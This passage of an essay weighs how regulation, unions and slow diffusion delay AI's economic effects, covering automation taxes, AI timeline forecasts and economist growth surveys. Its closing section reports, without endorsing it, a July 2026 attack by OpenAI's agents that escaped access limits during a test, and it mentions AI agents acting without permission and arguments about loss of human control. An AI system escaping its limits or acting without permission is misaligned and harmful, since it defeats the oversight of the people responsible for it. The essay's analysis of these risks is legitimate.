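The fund cost employers about $330 a year for each registered man. The economist Paul Hartman found that output per hour rose sharply under the agreement and that employers saved much more than they paid. Employers never had to pay the income guarantee, because cargo grew quickly, including during the Vietnam War.

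Much of the early saving came from harder work, since employers could now load more onto each sling. Dockworkers complained, and their union, the ILWU, demanded more machines. The guarantee also excluded newer men who were not yet fully registered. The agreement secured about a decade of cooperation, until the ILWU began a strike of more than 130 days in 1971, when containers were rapidly taking over. Guaranteed pay was among the union's main demands.

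A deal was unusually easy to reach on the docks because one association represented the employers and one union represented the workers, many of whom were close to retirement. The union also kept control over who worked on the docks, so it could still strike if employers stopped paying. Bookkeepers have no such union that could agree to a deal on their behalf.

Competition makes it harder for firms to buy out workers displaced by AI. If an established firm pays each displaced bookkeeper $100,000 and recovers the money over five years, it has to earn an extra $20,000 a year per job. A new firm with no bookkeepers to compensate can charge less. A levy on every firm that uses AI for bookkeeping would remove that advantage, but imposing one would require a law.

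### The case for going slower

Some economists think it can be right to slow automation even when automation makes a country richer. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, base their argument on displaced workers' difficulty borrowing. These workers' incomes fall at first and recover slowly as they retrain or find other work. They would like to borrow against their future earnings, but banks rarely lend to people without a job.

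A worker who is behind on his rent values money now far more than money later, while a firm compares the two at the market interest rate. Suppose automation would take $1 from his income this year and return $1.10 next year. At an interest rate of 4%, that looks like a good investment, but it is a bad deal for a worker who would give up $1.30 next year to have $1 today. Firms ignore this difference, so they automate too quickly.

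Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data on wages by occupation since 1980. In the model, half of the eventual automation takes 16 years without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. That policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

The policy raises overall welfare by only 0.20%, equivalent to a 0.20% increase in everyone's consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022), estimated the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the result depends heavily on how the model is built. Giving each worker in an automated occupation about $20,000 would help them as much as the policy does, but it would cost vastly more than the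 United States spends on workers displaced by trade.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) gives a different reason for delay. In their model, an extra dollar is worth more to someone whose income has just fallen than to someone whose job is safe. A tax on new machines slows the fall in wages in the affected jobs and gives workers time to leave. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine American jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, half would still be in routine jobs after about 26 years.

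In one economic model, the best tax on the machines and software that replaced routine work would have been 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, then gradually reduced. Automation lowered the affected workers' welfare by 1% to 3% in the model, and the tax would have eliminated that loss. The case for delay would be weaker if people could change jobs much faster. A similar calculation for Colombia, which cut its tariffs abruptly in 1990, found that workers would have had to move to other jobs at a rate of 20% a year to justify the speed of the reform, compared with an actual rate of about 3%.

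Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slowing technical progress itself. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, so the economy loses little, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. Many delays caused by law and opposition are probably more like slower progress than a tax. When a port terminal spends seven months negotiating over gate software, for example, the delay raises no money to compensate the clerks.

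Delay also helps less if nobody uses the time. Levy Yeyati found that when retraining places are extremely scarce, slowing the transition prevents fewer people from leaving work for good, because many still give up.

These models all use data from earlier displacements, when machines took over routine jobs or imports closed factories. AI could displace people faster, which would strengthen the case for slowing it down, but it could also bring larger gains, so people would forgo more by waiting. The models also leave out what customers may lose during a delay, such as an earlier diagnosis by AI.

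Beraja and Zorzi, like Lehr and Restrepo, recommend taxes that start early, when workers have had no time to adjust, and then fade. The timing of real restrictions is often nearly the opposite. Legislators tend to act after people have lost their jobs, and a licensing law or a ban without an expiry date can last long after the workers it protected have retired.

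## What delays would do to the timing of AI's economic effects

Any delay in using AI starts on the date AI becomes able to do the work. In November 2026, a prominent group of forecasters moved their estimate of that date much earlier.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The second is AI that beats top human experts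 at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of this arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

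They then estimated the arrival date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways, including these four.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
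| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods start from METR's estimate or from reports by Anthropic and its staff, so they are not independent. METR's estimate is also uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic was allowed to redact the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

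The group has also changed its mind quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace an AI company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

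If AI becomes capable sooner, the adoption lag may be longer. Suppose insurers, legislators and licensing boards will not be ready for AI bookkeepers until 2035, whenever the software arrives. The lag is three years if the software arrives in 2032 and eight years if it arrives in 2027. The economic effect comes no sooner in the second case. But if these institutions start preparing only when the software exists, and always need six years, then software that arrives five years earlier brings the economic effect five years sooner. The actual outcome is probably between these two cases, because an insurer can study the risks in advance but cannot collect claims data on a product that nobody uses.

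### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked each group to predict both what AI would be able to do and how it would affect the American economy.

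Respondents read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The researchers told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating AI could delay its use. The table shows the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts of annual growth.

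| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Outperforming all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
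| All things considered | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The median of 2.5% is slightly above most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are around 2%. The other three groups gave almost the same figure for that period. They differed more about the late 2040s under rapid progress. Superforecasters expected growth of 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. No group's median came near 30% a year, the level considered explosive growth.

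The forecasts for the late 2020s are weak evidence about the adoption lag, because they cover growth only up to the beginning of 2030, while the survey's scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. Someone who expected firms to use AI as soon as it became capable might still have forecast ordinary growth for the late 2020s.

The forecasts for 2045–49 are a better test because, in the rapid scenario, AI that outperforms people at most tasks would already have existed for about 15 years. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%, which would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. But the economists were very unsure, and their median estimates gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

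Economists in the survey expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of American work hours in 2030. Under rapid progress, where AI could outperform every paralegal and clerical worker, they still expected it to assist only 24.2% in 2030, rising to 62% by 2050.

These figures may be too cautious. The survey showed respondents historical data next to each question, which may have pulled their answers towards past growth. It also closed more than eight months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. In a shorter version in February 2026, with a different panel, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, which suggests that opinions about the technology were already changing. The median economist in the February panel still expected growth of 2.5% in the late 2020s.

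### How far economists blame resistance

Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion when they explained why very capable AI would raise growth so little. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Regulation is not among the six most common themes in their explanations of growth, though some economists mentioned it as a cause of slow adoption. One expected regulatory hurdles to help keep growth stable until 2030. Another thought regulation and a preference for human doctors would still protect many jobs in 2050, unless AI progressed rapidly. Organised opposition from workers hardly appears in the published examples, although one superforecaster mentioned a possible Luddite revolt. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists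 expect a long delay, but it does little to show that they expect social friction to cause most of it.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents who forecast the fastest growth tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs. A laboratory can use AI to design a drug without a licensing board's permission, but it needs approval to sell the drug.

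Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement over how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for about 16% of the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29, while disagreement over how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists may have pictured different AI systems when they read the same scenario, so the 16% probably includes some disagreement about technology. Even so, they would still disagree about growth if they all accepted the AI Futures Project's dates.

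### Three views of the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI from its diffusion, and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They argue that people and institutions can change only so fast, and that uses where mistakes are dangerous require long testing. The shallow adoption of 2026 fits their view so far. But today's best systems are only months old, so their slow uptake cannot show whether they will take ten years or 40 to spread.

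METR's findings suggest that change can be much faster, because AI appears to have transformed part of Anthropic's work within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI company is an unusually easy case, since its employees build the tools, know where they fail and can fix them quickly.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has predicted that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He points to large sectors that change slowly, such as health care, education and government, and argues that as intelligence becomes cheap, other limits matter more, especially people's willingness and ability to change how they work. The economists in the survey made a similar forecast. Their main forecast for growth is half a point higher than their forecast under slow progress.

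Slow sectors alone can't explain why Cowen's forecast is as low as half a percentage point of extra growth. If half the economy did not speed up, the other half would need to grow only one percentage point faster to add that much. The forecast therefore requires AI to have a modest effect in the fast sectors too. That could happen if human bottlenecks are common there, or if the fast sectors' prices fall so far that they make up a shrinking share of spending. Slow sectors may also speed up, as Utah's trials of AI prescribing suggest.

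Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay explosive growth but probably would not prevent it, because countries would have an incentive to allow AI. If one country allowed AI workers and grew by 10% a year while a similar country banned them and grew by 2%, the first economy would be more than twice the size of the second after ten years. The second country's government would find its ban increasingly hard to defend. Karger and colleagues summarise Erdil and Besiroglu as giving roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

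The spread of driverless taxis gives this argument some support, since New York's refusal did not stop them from reaching 14 other cities. But countries can refuse a useful technology for decades. Italy closed its last nuclear power stations in 1990 after a referendum and has managed without them since, partly by importing French electricity. A country that banned AI workers might likewise buy services from countries that allowed them, which would reduce the pressure to lift the ban. Erdil and Besiroglu also have a commercial interest in automation as co-founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

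Their forecast is compatible with a very long delay. AI could add half a percentage point to annual growth through the 2030s, as Cowen expects, and growth could still explode in the 2070s. Adoption figures from 2026 cannot rule that out. They are much stronger evidence against the expectation that the whole economy would use AI for new tasks within months of it becoming able to do them.

### Growth in capability and growth in impact

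A forecast of rapid AI progress can refer to AI's capabilities or to its effects on the world. Tom Davidson separated the two in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily" do, meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. AI's impact also depends on whether organisations prioritise those changes and whether the law allows them.

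Suppose AI does take three years to master those tasks, and firms start using it for some tasks two years after it masters them but for others only after 15 years. The first effects would appear in year 2 and the last in year 18, so the economic impact would grow over 16 years even though AI mastered the tasks in three.

The order in which sectors change would also depend on both technical difficulty and the obstacles described in earlier sections. The table gives a rough ranking based on those obstacles.

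| Work | Main obstacles | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside AI companies | Computing power | Already changing |
| Programming, marketing and translation | Checking the results | Early |
| Bookkeeping and customer service | Liability, old software, some laws | Fairly early |
| Diagnosis and prescribing | Approval, licences, patients who want a human | Late, though AI may assist much sooner |
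| American ports and California's public schools | Union contracts and laws | Late; the East Coast dockworkers' contract runs until 2030 |
| Therapy and religious ministry | Bans in some places, moral objections | Last, and perhaps never for many customers |

The economists' forecasts for occupations partly match this order. Most expected fewer jobs for clerks by 2030 and more for health professionals and personal care workers. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these forecasts and a common measure of how much language models could help with each occupation's tasks. That would make sense if the economists were considering demand, ageing and obstacles to adoption as well as what the models can do. But each economist ranked only ten occupational groups, so the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship.

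### Why AI research meets little resistance

An AI company can use a new model in its own research without winning customers' trust and usually without a regulator's approval. No licensing rule reserves the work for people. The researchers rarely belong to a union, and many own shares that may rise in value if the model succeeds. If the model writes bad code, tests often reveal it quickly, and most of the harm falls on the company itself.

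A shortage of chips still limits how many experiments can be run, however many AI researchers are available to design them, and a company may hold back a model it considers unsafe. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year.

Faster research could therefore improve AI a great deal while the rest of the economy barely changed. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 researchers who each do work worth $500,000 a year, and AI doubles what they produce. The extra $10 billion would be about 0.03% of American output, too little to notice in the growth figures. The larger effect would come later, when other firms used the improved models, and licensing rules, insurers and suspicious customers could delay that use.

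### Unused ability and its release

If AI improves faster than firms can use it, tasks that AI could do but people still do build up. In an invented example, the share of work AI can do rises by ten percentage points a year for eight years. Restrictions limit the increase in AI use to three points a year until the government lifts them at the end of year 8. Each year after that, firms adopt AI for half of the remaining tasks that it could do but people still do.

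| Year | AI could do | Firms use AI for | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 12% | 28% |
| 8 | 80% | 24% | 56% |
| 9 | 80% | 52% | 28% |
| 10 | 80% | 66% | 14% |

In year 9, use rises by 28 points, nearly three times the largest annual increase without restrictions. The restrictions would have protected workers for eight years, but far more of them would then be exposed at once. Levy Yeyati's model of retraining queues suggests that many of those workers would never return to work. A government could avoid much of this by lifting the restrictions in stages.

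In practice, the delayed gains would probably arrive more slowly once the obstacles were removed. Firms that had been unable to use AI would still have to reorganise their work around it, just as AT&T had to reorganise before it could replace its operators. They would also all want computing power at the same time. Even in the North American iron mines, the gains from looser work rules took most of a decade to arrive.

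Firms can also start using more of AI's abilities without any change in the law. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that American routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, have disappeared mostly during recessions. Many of those jobs were in industries that recessions hit hard anyway, but a manager who avoided a fight over automation in good years may be unable to avoid one when sales fall. If firms behave the same way with AI, a recession could cause several years of postponed job losses at once.

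While this unused ability builds up, output and employment are poor measures of what AI can do. In year 8 of the example, AI could do 80% of the work, but firms use it for 24%. Growth figures for that year would look much the same if AI could do only 24%. A government that waited for the figures to change before preparing would have no warning of what happens in year 9.

AI companies' revenue might give an earlier signal. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered using revenue to forecast when AI could replace programmers, though they preferred estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work. But revenue understates what AI can do where the law stops customers from buying the product, as with AI therapy in Illinois.

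Direct tests of AI systems don't depend on customers, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AI companies hold much of the best evidence and may not want to publish it.

Long delays could also slow technical progress, so the stock of unused ability might grow less than in the example. AI companies spend heavily on chips because they expect customers to pay for the results. If chips stay competitive for five years but most customers can't legally buy AI services for six, a company may never recover its money. Investors who foresaw this would pay for fewer chips, and AI would improve more slowly. The effect would be weaker if governments funded the research for military reasons, or if the remaining customers spent enough to fund it.

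### Whether danger could come before disruption

Some researchers think AI could become extremely dangerous while growth and employment still look normal. Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that people could lose the ability to control what happens next before growth accelerated, and he therefore opposed using economic output to judge how close the world is to a crisis caused by AI.

Regulation, worker opposition and public distrust make it easier to imagine AI becoming dangerous before it replaces many workers. They delay AI in hospitals and accounting firms much more than in AI companies' own research, so the most capable systems could improve quickly while having little effect on jobs. Several dangerous uses also don't require a licence, a willing customer or workers' consent, such as criminals using AI to break into computers or AI agents acting without permission. The July 2026 attack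 by OpenAI's agents came in a year when most surveyed executives had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity.

Lifland and colleagues consider the danger urgent. They think AI companies are not on course to build a superhuman AI researcher that reliably shares human aims, and that using an unreliable one to design its successors would be extremely risky. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

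Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would probably speed up economic growth noticeably before anyone built a system powerful enough to take over the world. He reasoned that somebody would probably build a weaker but still extremely valuable version first, and that firms would use it. Social friction weakens this argument, because firms may be unable to use the weaker version before its successor appears. If each generation of AI lasted six months and the average firm needed three years to adopt one, six generations could pass before the first had its full effect.

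Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, with research playing a smaller part. Research needs experiments, equipment and many different skills, so AI that could do all of it should already be able to do many other jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's abilities will stay confined to research, but a weaker reason to expect firms to use those abilities in time to provide a warning.

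Narayanan and Kapoor object that danger depends on deployment too. An AI system can do less harm if it doesn't control bank accounts, power stations or weapons, and organisations have their own reasons to limit its access. By this reasoning, slow adoption reduces the danger from AI as well as its economic benefits. The attack in July shows that a system can escape such limits during a test, but the attack harmed one company and was far less serious than a loss of human control.

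Slow adoption can also make people less safe, because defenders may face restrictions that attackers ignore. A hospital that needs a year to approve an AI security tool could spend that year exposed to attackers who use the same technology. Most of the laws and contracts that delay the use of AI workers would do little to reduce the danger from research inside AI companies. Illinois's law restricting AI therapy, for example, does not stop a developer in another state from training a more powerful system. A government worried about this danger would need rules on development, and it might have to adopt them while unemployment was low and most voters had seen little change at work.
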